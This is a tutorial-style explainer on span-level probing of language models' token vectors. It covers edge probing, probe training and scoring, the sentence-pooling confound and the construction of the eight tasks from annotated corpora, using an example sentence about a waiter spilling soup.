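# Span-level probing: testing language models' token representations for syntactic and semantic structure

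## Token vectors, probes and the structures they are tested for

Span-level probing tests what a language model's internal vectors encode about the grammar and meaning of particular words and phrases. A researcher runs a trained model over sentences that people have annotated, collects the vectors for one or two spans of text, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the annotation from those vectors alone. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version, edge probing. They put eight kinds of annotation into a common format and tested four pretrained models on them.

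The sentence "The waiter spilled the soup because he slipped" contains nearly all the structures these probes test for. Jurafsky and Martin (2023) use its first half to illustrate the agent of an event in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*.

### From words to vectors

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next. In an example from the current draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" should get a high probability after "so long and thanks for", and "of" should get a low one.

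Strictly speaking, the model works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the splitting happens before anything else. English words mostly stay whole, but other languages fare differently: Jurafsky and Martin show a German title of Einstein's in which 12 words become 27 tokens. One common method of splitting is byte-pair encoding, which University of Washington lecture slides on *Tokenization* set out step by step. It starts with single characters as the vocabulary, counts which two neighbouring tokens occur together most often in a collection of documents, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A very frequent word like "the" soon becomes one token. A rarer one may stay in pieces, so a tokenizer might keep "waiter" whole and split "spilled" into "spill" and "ed". (This is a nuisance for probing, since annotators label words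 and the model produces vectors for tokens.)

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length: 768 numbers in the smaller of the two BERT models that Tenney and colleagues probed, 1,024 in the larger. At this point the entry for "slipped" is the same in every sentence, apart from some added information about position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. Both are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, as a weighted sum, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the result as a running total. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the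 vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output,

so it equals the starting vector plus whatever all the layers so far have added.

The result is a contextual vector, the numbers a model computes for one token at one layer after taking in information from other tokens. The vectors for "slipped" in "he slipped" and "he slipped her a note" start out nearly identical and become more different in later layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a review of over 150 studies of BERT, cites findings that BERT's later layers produce more context-specific vectors, and that the vectors of an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its senses. If the tokenizer keeps all eight words of the waiter sentence whole, the smaller BERT computes 96 contextual vectors for them, one per word per layer.

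Models differ in which other tokens can influence a token's vector. BERT is trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so its attention runs in both directions. GPT, Llama and most other models in use today predict each token from the ones before it, and their attention runs only backwards. In "the waiter spilled the soup", such a model's vector for "soup" is the same whether the next word is "because" or "bowl", so it can't encode whether the waiter spilled the soup or a soup bowl. BERT's vector can, because it also draws on the words that follow. A left-to-right model's poor score at some position may therefore reflect only the order of processing, and is weak evidence of how much grammar the model has learned.

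Probing papers often call the model under study the encoder. Elsewhere the word tends to mean only BERT-like models, but Tenney and colleagues use it for both BERT and GPT, and that wider sense is more useful here.

### What the annotation marks

Annotators mark a sentence on several levels, two of which give each word its own annotation. For the waiter sentence, these annotations are as follows, counting positions from zero.

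| Position | Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | determiner | waiter | determiner |
| 1 | waiter | noun | spilled | subject |
| 2 | spilled | verb | none | root |
| 3 | the | determiner | soup | determiner |
| 4 | soup | noun | spilled | object |
| 5 | because | conjunction | slipped | clause marker |
| 6 | he | pronoun | slipped | subject |
| 7 | slipped | verb | spilled | adverbial clause |

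A **part of speech** is a word's grammatical class. The word alone is often enough to identify it, as with "the", but "spilled" is a verb here and works like an adjective in "the spilled soup".

A **dependency** analysis links each word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically, and labels the link with the type of relation. "Soup" depends on "spilled" as its object. "Spilled" has no head and is the root of the sentence. The because-clause attaches to "spilled" through its own verb, "slipped", so "slipped" depends on a word five positions back.

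**Constituents** are runs of words that function as a unit. "The soup" is a noun phrase, which "it" could replace without changing the rest of the sentence. "Spilled the soup because he slipped" is a verb phrase that contains "the soup". "Waiter spilled" is not a constituent, although the two words are adjacent.

The remaining levels concern meaning. A **named entity** is something the text refers to by name, and its label gives its type, such as person, organization or location. The waiter sentence has none, since "the waiter" only describes someone. In "Marco spilled the soup because he slipped", "Marco" would get the label person. The type can depend on context. Tenney and colleagues give the example "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", where "Disney" is an organization. In a biography of Walt Disney, the same name would be a person.

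A **semantic role** records what part a phrase plays in an event. The waiter is the agent of the spilling, and the soup is the patient, the thing affected. The usual annotation scheme labels the agent ARG0 and the patient ARG1. A phrase's role can differ from its grammatical relation. In "the soup spilled", the soup is the subject but still the patient. "Because he slipped" has the role of cause with respect to "spilled". A waiter who slipped is arguably not much of an agent, since he never meant to spill anything. A finer annotation, semantic proto-roles, marks properties such as awareness or change of state separately, and Tenney and colleagues probe for those as well.

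**Coreference** holds between two expressions that refer to the same thing, here "the waiter" and "he". The referent of "he" is easy to identify because "he" would be an odd way to refer to soup. The referent of "they" is harder to identify in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", which Tenney and colleagues take from a set of sentences built to be grammatically ambiguous. The grammar allows "they" to refer to either "characters" or "audiences", so a reader has to think about who wants people to be happy.

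### Training and scoring a probe

In a basic probing experiment, researchers run the encoder over human-annotated sentences and store its vectors. They pair each vector with the label of the word it belongs to and train a classifier on some of the pairs. They then score the classifier's predictions on pairs from sentences not used to train it.

The encoder is frozen, so its weights do not change while the probe trains. If they did, the encoder could learn the labels during the experiment, and the score would reflect what it can be taught. The probe is tested on held-out sentences because a classifier can do well on its training examples by memorizing them.

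Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, puts the recipe in symbols. A model f turns an input x into vectors f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g maps those vectors to a linguistic property z. The simplest useful g is a linear classifier. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with h for the vector, its prediction is

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b).

The matrix W has one row of weights for each possible label. Multiplying W by h and adding the constants b gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only W and b. With ten part-of-speech tags and vectors of 768 numbers, the probe has 7,690 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical language model. Some probes add a hidden layer with a non-linear step, which lets them find patterns that a weighted sum can't capture.

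Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. A probe that correctly tags seven of the eight words in the waiter sentence has an accuracy of 87.5%.

Accuracy is a less useful measure when the probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every label, as the probes of Tenney and colleagues do. Suppose there are ten entity spans and twenty possible types, with one correct type per span. The probe then makes 200 decisions, and 190 of them should be no. A probe that always predicted no would be 95% accurate but would never identify an entity's type.

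F1 avoids this by ignoring the correct noes. It combines precision, the share of the probe's yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true labels that the probe finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Say that eight of the ten spans are people and two are places, and that the probe answers as follows.

| Label | True labels | Yes answers | Correct yes answers | F1 |
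|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| place | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| both, pooled | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0.73 |

The yes answers outnumber the spans because the probe can assign both labels to the same span. Pooled precision is 8/12 and pooled recall is 8/10, which gives an F1 of 0.73. This is the micro-averaged F1, a single score computed from the counts summed over all labels. The macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the two labels' separate scores, is 0.60. Frequent labels dominate the micro-average, so it can be high even when the probe does badly on a rare label. Tenney and colleagues report micro-averaged F1 within each task, multiplied by 100, and a plain average across tasks.

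A probe's score means little by itself. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe and its annotated data as well as on the encoder and its training data, and some labels are easy to guess without context, as "determiner" is from the word "the". Probing results are difficult to interpret mostly because it is hard to tell which of these factors a score reflects.

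### Why look for labels nobody supplied

BERT and GPT learned from running text by predicting missing or upcoming tokens, and BERT also learned to predict whether two sentences were adjacent. Their training text had no labels marking "waiter" as a noun or linking "he" to the waiter. If such labels are nonetheless easier to recover from the models' vectors than from the words alone, then learning to predict words has probably led the models to organize text in ways that linguists would recognize.

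There is some reason to expect this. After "The waiters who spilled the soup", "were" is a far better guess than "was", although the nearest noun is singular, so a model that keeps track of the subject will predict better than one that relies on the nearest noun. Jurafsky and Martin make a similar case for meaning. Someone who doesn't know the word "difficult" can learn a good deal about it from seeing it near "steep hill" and "decision", where "hard" also appears.

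But a model could also predict well by relying on a very large stock of surface patterns, with little general grammar. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on how these models work internally, addresses this question and concludes that they seem to have reusable mechanisms for some grammatical behaviours, but that these mechanisms depend on how frequent the material is and remain only partly understood. The survey treats probing as evidence about what a model encodes, to be read alongside behavioural tests and experiments that alter the model's internal states.

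That division of labour is needed because a model may not use a label that a probe can decode. As Barez and colleagues point out, a vector can carry information that is left over from earlier processing and not used in any later computation.

Probing predates BERT. Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to assess their quality in more detail than performance in applications allowed. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to a neural translation system. Unlike older phrase- and syntax-based systems, it had no grammatical properties explicitly built in, so they asked what kind of syntax it had learned, and how much.

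Researchers still use much the same method on newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained one linear and one non-linear probe on each layer of several modern language models to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The 2026 version concludes that transformers keep information about inflection across their layers, while the word's identity gives way to more compact representations suited to prediction.

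## Probing a span and probing a whole-sentence vector

Much early probing work tested vectors for whole sentences rather than for individual words. A sentence vector, also called a sentence embedding, represents a sentence of any length as a fixed-size list of numbers. This is convenient for applications such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, because reviews differ in length but the classifier needs inputs of the same size.

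Pooling combines many vectors into one. The simplest method averages the word vectors, and another keeps the largest value in each position. A recurrent network, the main architecture before transformers, processes the words in order and updates a running state, so its final state can serve as the sentence vector. With BERT, researchers often use the vector of a special token at the start of the text.

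### Length, words and word order

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested sentence vectors for three basic properties of the sentence: its length, the words it contains, and their order. They mainly compared averages of context-free word vectors with vectors from an autoencoder, a recurrent network trained to compress a sentence into a vector and then regenerate the sentence from it. They trained the probes on examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on examples from another 25,000.

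To predict sentence length, the probe had to choose among eight ranges, and always choosing the most common one would have given 20.1% accuracy. The autoencoder's vectors gave 82% to 87% when they had enough dimensions. The averaged word vectors gave 45% to 65%, even though averaging divides by the number of words. Adi and colleagues traced most of this to the size of the averaged vectors. The numbers in word vectors are scattered around zero, so averaging more of them usually gives a result closer to zero, and long sentences end up with smaller vectors. When they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, accuracy fell only slightly.

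The word-order task gave the probe a sentence vector plus the vectors of two words from the sentence, and the probe had to predict which word came first. Chance is 50%. The probe reached 91% with vectors from the largest autoencoder. It reached 70% with averaged word vectors, although "The waiter spilled the soup" and "The soup spilled the waiter" have the same average. So Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two words alone. This lowered the 70% score by only about three percentage points, so the probe had relied mostly on general patterns of English, such as "the" tending to come before a noun, and very little on the sentence vector. The autoencoder's score dropped much further, so its vectors did encode word order.

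### Ten tasks for one vector

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, objected to those extra word inputs as "polluting sentence-level evaluation", so their probes get only the sentence vector. Each of their ten tasks has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books, with grammatical labels from an automatic parser. The table gives accuracy in percent for always guessing the most common answer, for averaged word vectors, and for a recurrent encoder trained to translate English into German.

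| What the probe predicts | Common answer | Averaged words | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 79.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 56.0 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 52.3 |
| Sequence of top constituents | 5.0 | 68.1 | 82.2 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 72.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
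| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 90.9 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.5 |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 76.2 |

The top constituents are the phrases directly below the sentence node, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Tree depth is the length of the longest path from the root down to a word. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences in a way that removed this correlation.

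The tense results matter most for comparing sentence probes with span probes. To stop the probe from memorizing verbs, Conneau and colleagues made sure that no target verb form occurred in both the training and the test sentences. Plain averages still came within two points of the translation encoder because sentences are repetitive. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The corresponding figures for subject number and object number are 75.9% and 78.7%.

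"The waiter spilled the soup because he slipped" is one of these repetitive sentences. Its main verb, "spilled", is in the past tense, and so is "slipped". A probe could therefore get the right answer from a vector that held no trace of "spilled" at all. (Even a recurrent encoder with random, untrained weights scored 89.2 on tense, though it started from pretrained word vectors.)

Conneau and colleagues released the tasks with SentEval, a toolkit that runs any sentence encoder through a standard set of tests. *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders*, by Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues, adapts nine of the ten tasks to French, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. It compares transformers, including a multilingual BERT, with ELMo, a recurrent language model that reads in both directions. On the task of identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains,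 the transformers scored close to zero in every language. Ravishankar and colleagues took this and similar gaps as a sign that recurrent processing retains low-level information better. But they averaged ELMo's vectors over the sentence, while for BERT they used only the vector of the opening marker. Averaging preserves word identity very well, as the 91.6 in the table shows, so this difference in pooling may explain much of the gap.

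Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, used BERT's vector for the opening marker to predict 68 sentence-level features, including the share of each part of speech and the average length of dependency links. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true values, compared with 0.38 for sentence length alone, so the vector clearly contained more than length. For features of the parse tree's shape, the correlations were 0.78 with BERT's vector and 0.70 with length alone, a much smaller improvement.

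### The pooling confound

Tenney and colleagues explain that they chose to probe spans because a sentence vector pools information from the whole sentence. When a probe succeeds on that vector, a researcher can't tell whether the information was in the vectors for the phrase of interest or came from clues elsewhere in the sentence.

One remedy is to choose the sentences more carefully. In "The waiter spilled the soup because he is clumsy", the two verbs differ in tense, so counting past-tense verbs no longer gives the answer. Researchers can also build pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under test. This works, but someone has to construct the sentences, usually from templates, and they tend to be simpler than real text.

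Many linguistic questions are about a particular phrase, and better test sentences would not be enough to answer them with a probe on the sentence vector. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an encoder represents "the waiter" as the agent of the spilling. Such a probe could learn to predict whether the sentence has an agent, but it could not identify the agent, because its output is a label from a fixed list that doesn't include phrases like "the waiter". The researcher has to give the probe another input that specifies the phrase.

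One obvious fix is to give the probe a word vector alongside the sentence vector, as Adi and colleagues did. The probe would get the sentence vector and a context-free vector for "waiter", and would predict whether the waiter is the agent. But waiters are often agents and soup hardly ever is, so the probe could do well from the word alone, much as it did on word order. A context-free vector also can't distinguish between occurrences of a repeated word. In "The waiter blamed another waiter", both waiters would have the same vector, though only the first is the agent. Using the contextual vector of one particular "waiter" instead solves the second problem, but the researcher is then already probing a span, and including the sentence vector only brings back the confound.

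### What a span probe gains and loses

A span probe gets only the contextual vectors inside the spans it has to label. Counting from zero and leaving out the end position, "the waiter" is [0, 2), "spilled" is [2, 3) and "the soup" is [3, 5). For semantic roles, the waiter sentence yields at least two separate examples:

- spilled [2, 3) and the waiter [0, 2): ARG0, the agent
- spilled [2, 3) and the soup [3, 5): ARG1, the patient

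A probe on the sentence vector would have the same input in both cases, so it would have to give the same output. The span probe can distinguish the two relations because its inputs differ. It can use information from the rest of the sentence only if the encoder has put that information into the vectors in the spans.

A sentence probe can learn to detect that "Washington spilled the soup in Washington" mentions a place, but a span probe has to label [0, 1) as a person and [5, 6) as a location. The two words have identical context-free vectors, so a probe trained on those vectors would give both the same label. If a probe on contextual vectors labels both correctly, the encoder must have added the information that distinguishes them.

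Because every example has a position and a label, researchers can also break the scores down. Tenney and colleagues sorted their dependency examples by the number of tokens between a word and its head. In the waiter sentence, "soup" is one token away from its head, "spilled", and "slipped" is four tokens away from it. With ELMo's vectors, F1 fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight tokens between them. With a version of ELMo whose weights above the word level were random, F1 fell rapidly. A single score for a whole sentence could not show this difference. They could also score agents and patients separately from looser roles such as cause and purpose.

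Span probing is poorly suited to properties of the whole sentence, such as length, tree depth and the order of two clauses. Most of the 68 features in Miaschi and colleagues' study are of this kind. One could define the whole sentence as a span, [0, 8) in this case, but that is sentence pooling again. The older tasks are still the right tool for such properties, and Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) used sentence-level tests to compare BERT's layers.

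A span probe also needs someone to mark the spans. Tenney and colleagues use gold spans, whose boundaries come from human annotation, so the probe never has to find them. If it labels "the soup" as a noun phrase, this shows that the vectors help to distinguish noun phrases from other phrases, but not that they distinguish "the soup" from "waiter spilled", which is not a phrase. Tenney and colleagues therefore warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that must both find and label the spans.

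Span probing also pools vectors, unless the span is a single token. "The soup" has two contextual vectors, and the probe combines them into one before it predicts anything. It might recognize a noun phrase mostly from "the". With a long span, the confound returns almost in full. For example, the verb phrase "spilled the soup because he slipped" covers six of the sentence's eight words. But the span's boundaries are known, so the clues can only have come from the vectors of those six tokens. The method of combining vectors can also affect the score. *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (2020) compares a wide range of methods on six tasks, including constituent labelling, semantic roles and coreference.

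### Word-level probes before edge probing

Shi, Padhi and Knight probed below the level of the sentence before Tenney and colleagues did. In their 2016 study of translation systems, they introduced the sentence-level tense and top-constituent tasks that Conneau and colleagues later adopted, and they also predicted the parts of speech of individual words.

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) extended the word-level approach in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained translation systems from English into several languages, froze them, and trained a classifier on the encoder's vector for one word at a time. The classifier had access to the other words only through that vector, a restriction that edge probing keeps. They predicted parts of speech and also semantic tags, which draw finer distinctions than parts of speech do. "Herself" is a pronoun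 in both "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", but its semantic tag is reflexive in the first sentence and emphasizing in the second.

Giving each word its most frequent part of speech was already 92.0% accurate, and using the top layer of the translation encoders was no real improvement, at 90.5% to 92.5% depending on the target language. For semantic tags, the top layer did better, at 87.7% to 88.6%, compared with 82.0% for the most frequent tag. Since the classifier got only one vector, this improvement suggests that the encoder had added useful information about the context.

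A single word's vector can also contain information about the larger phrases around it. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, trained probes to predict the labels of the constituents above a word in the parse tree. For "soup", the smallest constituent is the noun phrase "the soup", the next is the verb phrase that starts with "spilled", and above that is the whole sentence. The table shows accuracy in percent for the top layer of a translation encoder and for a baseline that always guesses the word's most frequent label.

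| Constituent above the word | Baseline | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|
| first | 82 | 91 |
| second | 54 | 78 |
| third | 45 | 68 |

The word alone predicts constituents less well further up the tree, and the encoder's advantage over the baseline is much larger for the second and third constituents than for the first.

Blevins and colleagues also probed pairs of words. They gave a probe the vectors of two words and their element-by-element product, and trained it to predict whether one word was the head of the other. The best layer of a recurrent language model reached 80%, against 50% for context-free vectors. The task was fairly easy, since each true pair was matched with only one false pair, made of the same word and a random other word from the sentence. The probe might have to distinguish "soup" and "spilled" from "soup" and "he", but it never had to find the head of "soup" among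 all seven other words.

In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) extended this kind of analysis to phrases. They found that a recurrent language model's vectors changed abruptly at phrase boundaries, and used this to build vectors for whole spans. Spans of the same grammatical type formed clusters. They also found that the vector for "it" in one sentence was very similar to the vector for "government", the main word of the phrase "it" referred to. They then tested whether such similarities were enough to match pronouns with what they refer to, without training on coreference labels.

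Edge probing put the single words, pairs and phrases from these studies into one format with one probe design. This let researchers compare results for, say, dependencies and coreference on the same encoder, which had been difficult when every study used its own classifier and data.

### A word's vector also describes its neighbours

A span probe's only input is the span's vectors, so if the probe succeeds, the information is in those vectors. But it may have come from words outside the span, because contextual vectors hold a great deal of information about other words. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) measured how much by probing the vector of each word in a sentence for facts about a different word.

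They generated thousands of five-word sentences of one fixed form, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", and trained a separate probe for each position. One probe predicted whether the subject was singular or plural from the vector for "questioned", and others did so from the vector for "judge" or for either "the". The past tense matters because "questioned" has the same form after "lawyer" and "lawyers", whereas "questions" would show that the subject is singular. As a check, they ran the same probes on context-free vectors. These probes did no better than chance at every position except that of the word whose property was being predicted. Any above-chance accuracy from contextual vectors at the other positions therefore had to come from context.

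BERT and ELMo strongly encoded the subject's number and animacy at all five positions. With GPT, the probes did no better than chance on the word before the subject, because a left-to-right model's vector for a word can't contain information about later words. They were nearly perfect on most of the positions from the subject onwards. Probes recovered the subject's gender ("waiter" or "waitress") almost perfectly from BERT's vector for the subject itself, but with only around 75% accuracy at every other position.

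Most strikingly, GPT's vector for the object contained more information about the subject, several words back, than about the object itself. Klafka and Ettinger probed the last layer, where a model trained to predict the next word may keep mainly what helps with that prediction. But they report the same overall patterns in the layer before it.

Short sentences might exaggerate the effect, since no two words are far apart. But the results were much the same for longer sentences, such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", apart from some loss in ELMo at the far end of the sentence. When the probe had to identify which of 30 nouns the subject was, accuracy was far above chance but well short of 100%. A word's vector seems to hold general features of its neighbours more reliably than their identities.

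Attention complicates the contrast with sentence vectors. It is a weighted sum over other positions, so the encoder has already done some pooling before the probe is applied. When a probe labels "the soup" as the patient of "spilled", the vectors for "the soup" may represent that role directly. Or they may hold only cues that the probe has learned to combine, such as an inanimate noun, an animate subject and a preceding verb. Success at one position also doesn't rule out success elsewhere. To claim that the role of "the soup" is stored at "the soup", a researcher should also run the same probe on the vector for "because" and show that it does worse.

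## Turning annotated sentences into labelled spans

Edge probing stores every annotation in the same form: one or two spans and a set of labels. In the notation of Tenney and colleagues, a sentence is a list of tokens [t₀, t₁, …, tₙ], and each item for the probe to label is an edge

{s₁, s₂, L}.

The first span, s₁ = [i, j), starts at token i and stops just before token j. The second span, s₂, has the same form, but tasks about a single word or phrase omit it. L contains zero or more labels from a list specific to the task. The term "edge" comes from graphs. A dependency analysis is a graph whose edges link words to their heads. The format splits the graph into these edges, and the probe predicts each edge's label separately. A constituent or an entity counts as an edge with only one end.

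### The waiter sentence as probe data

The file format appears in jiant's *Edge Probing*, the documentation for the toolkit that contains Tenney and colleagues' code. Following its examples, the semantic roles of "spilled" would look like this:

```
{ "text": "The waiter spilled the soup because he slipped",
  "targets": [
    { "span1": [2, 3], "span2": [0, 2], "label": "ARG0" },
    { "span1": [2, 3], "span2": [3, 5], "label": "ARG1" },
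    { "span1": [2, 3], "span2": [5, 8], "label": "ARGM-CAU" } ] }
```

The last label marks a cause. The file uses square brackets on both sides, but the end position is excluded. Because the probe labels each target separately, it can label both the waiter and the soup as the agent, although a verb normally has only one.

The table has one example for each of the eight tasks. The waiter sentence has no named entity and no suitable pair of nouns for relation classification, so those two rows use other sentences.

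| Task | First span | Second span | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | soup [4, 5) | none | noun |
| Constituents | the soup [3, 5) | none | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | soup [4, 5) | its head, spilled [2, 3) | object |
| Entities | Marco [0, 1), in "Marco spilled the soup" | none | person |
| Semantic roles | spilled [2, 3) | The waiter [0, 2) | ARG0 |
| Semantic proto-roles | spilled [2, 3) | The waiter [0, 2) | existed before, existed during, existed after |
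| Coreference | The waiter [0, 2) | he [6, 7) | true |
| Relations | Soup [0, 1), in "Soup caused the stain" | stain [3, 4) | cause and effect |

These positions index the annotators' words. If a model's tokenizer splits "spilled" into "spill" and "ed", the verb's span becomes [2, 4) and "the soup" moves to [4, 6). Tenney and colleagues automate this adjustment by aligning the original text with the tokenizer's output.

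### The corpora behind the eight tasks

The tasks for parts of speech, constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference use OntoNotes 5.0. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, OntoNotes is a large corpus covering several genres and languages, annotated by hand for syntax, semantics and discourse.

AllenNLP, a toolkit for language processing, reads the entities and semantic roles in OntoNotes as sequences of tags rather than labelled spans, according to its documentation. Each word gets one tag, with B marking the first word of a span, I a later word inside it and O a word outside any span. For the verb "spilled", the first five words would have the tags B-ARG0, I-ARG0, B-V, B-ARG1 and I-ARG1. Coreference mentions, the expressions that refer to something, already have start and end positions, but the end position is included in the span. "The soup" is therefore (3, 4), and copying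 those numbers unchanged into the edge-probing format, which excludes the end position, would select only "the".

Some label lists are broader than the task names suggest. The 18 entity types in OntoNotes cover more than names. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the eight tasks on newer models, gives the example "165 yuan", labelled as money. The 66 semantic-role labels include some for words that refer back to an argument, such as "who" in "the waiter who spilled the soup", and others for the later parts of an argument that is split in two. Tenney and colleagues leave both kinds of label out of their reported score.

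The other three tasks need different corpora, because OntoNotes lacks the annotation:

- **Dependencies** come from the English Web Treebank, in the version that follows Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme designed to work across languages.
- **Semantic proto-roles** come from two sets. SPR1 is based on the Penn Treebank and SPR2 on the English Web Treebank. A pair can have several labels at once, since the waiter may both exist before the spilling and be aware of it. Tenney and colleagues describe the second span as the head word of the argument, but the example in jiant's documentation uses a whole phrase, "The main reason".
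- **Relations** come from SemEval 2010 Task 8, a shared task for which the organizers collected sentences from the web and marked two nouns in each. There are nine relation types, and each can run in either direction. In "Soup caused the stain" the first noun is the cause, while in "The stain came from the soup" it is the effect, so these are two different labels. With one more label for all other relations, that makes 19.

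Tenney and colleagues use a second, harder coreference set, Definite Pronoun Resolution, which contains ambiguous sentences like the one about characters who entertain audiences. In that sentence, the pair "Characters" and "they" is labelled true, and the pair "audiences" and "they" is labelled false.

The datasets differ greatly in size. The table uses the counts from jiant's documentation, which corrects several errors in the published paper's counts. For example, the paper gives 248,000 training items for OntoNotes coreference, but the correct number is 207,830.

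| Task | Corpus | Labels | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | OntoNotes | 48 | 2,070,382 | 212,121 |
| Constituents | OntoNotes | 30 | 1,851,590 | 190,535 |
| Semantic roles | OntoNotes | 66 | 598,983 | 61,716 |
| Coreference | OntoNotes | 2 | 207,830 | 27,800 |
| Dependencies | English Web Treebank | 49 | 203,919 | 25,049 |
| Entities | OntoNotes | 18 | 128,738 | 12,586 |
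| Proto-roles | SPR1 | 18 | 7,611 | 1,055 |
| Relations | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 19 | 6,851 | 2,717 |
| Proto-roles | SPR2 | 20 | 4,925 | 582 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 2 | 1,787 | 949 |

The part-of-speech probe has more than a thousand times as many training items as the probe for hard pronouns. A low pronoun score could mean either that the vectors lack the information or that 1,787 examples were too few for the probe to learn to extract it. The pronoun scores are also much noisier. Even after averaging five runs, Tenney and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 3 points either way, or 6 for the larger BERT, compared with half a point or less for the OntoNotes tasks. Even the large datasets contain less variety than their size suggests, because many of their test items also occur in the training data.

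### Labelling a span is easier than finding it

All eight tasks use gold spans, so the probe only has to label them. Tenney and colleagues chose this to isolate single phenomena and to use one kind of score for every task. It makes most of the tasks much easier than the ones they are named after.

The waiter sentence shows how much the gold spans give away. A sentence of eight tokens has 36 possible spans. In a standard parse, eight of them are constituents:

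- the whole sentence [0, 8)
- The waiter [0, 2)
- spilled the soup because he slipped [2, 8)
- the soup [3, 5)
- because he slipped [5, 8)
- he slipped [6, 8)
- he [6, 7)
- slipped [7, 8)

The constituent probe gets these eight and has to name their types. It never sees the other 28.

In dependency labelling, the annotation supplies the head. The probe is given "soup" and "spilled" and only has to label "soup" as the object. It could do this quite well by learning that a noun paired with an earlier verb is usually an object, without any information about which verb the noun belongs to. A high score therefore doesn't show that the head can be found from the vectors.

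In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tested the two abilities separately. In arc classification, the labelling task, the probe gets two linked words and predicts the type of link. In arc prediction, it gets two words and predicts whether they are linked. On the English Web Treebank, a linear probe on the eighth layer of the smaller BERT scored 93.4 at classification but 86.5 at prediction, even though guessing would score about 50 at prediction and much less at classification, which has dozens of relations to choose from.

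Even arc prediction is easier than parsing. A parser has to choose the head of "soup" from seven other words, six of which are wrong. A probe that misjudged 13.5% of both linked and unlinked pairs would accept an average of 0.8 wrong heads for "soup" alone. A parser avoids some of these errors by comparing the candidates and keeping the best, but it must get every word's head right to produce a correct tree.

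Edge-probing scores are not comparable with a parser's, mainly because the probe is given the annotated spans and only has to label them. If a parser finds 90% of the constituents in a text and labels 95% of those correctly, it recovers 85.5% of the labelled constituents, and it loses further points for any spans it wrongly proposes. A probe that labels equally well scores 95%. The same applies to systems for entities and semantic roles, which normally have to find the spans as well.

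### Making negative examples

Most labelling tasks need no negative examples, because every item has a correct label and the other labels are wrong. A yes-or-no task does need them, but corpora record only the links and phrases that exist, so researchers have to construct the negative examples themselves. Their choices partly determine how hard the task is.

For OntoNotes coreference, Tenney and colleagues take all pairs of mentions that the annotators did not mark as coreferent. OntoNotes marks an expression as a mention only if it corefers with something, so "the soup" would be included only if the text referred to it again. Suppose the next sentence is "It stained the carpet". The waiter sentence then has three mentions and three pairs:

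- The waiter and he: true
- The waiter and the soup: false
- the soup and he: false

Coreference links that the annotators missed, or that their guidelines excluded, also become negatives. Many negatives are easy. For example, a probe can rule out a link between "he" and "the soup" from gender and animacy, without tracking which entity each mention refers to. In the hard-pronoun set, each negative involves an equally plausible candidate.

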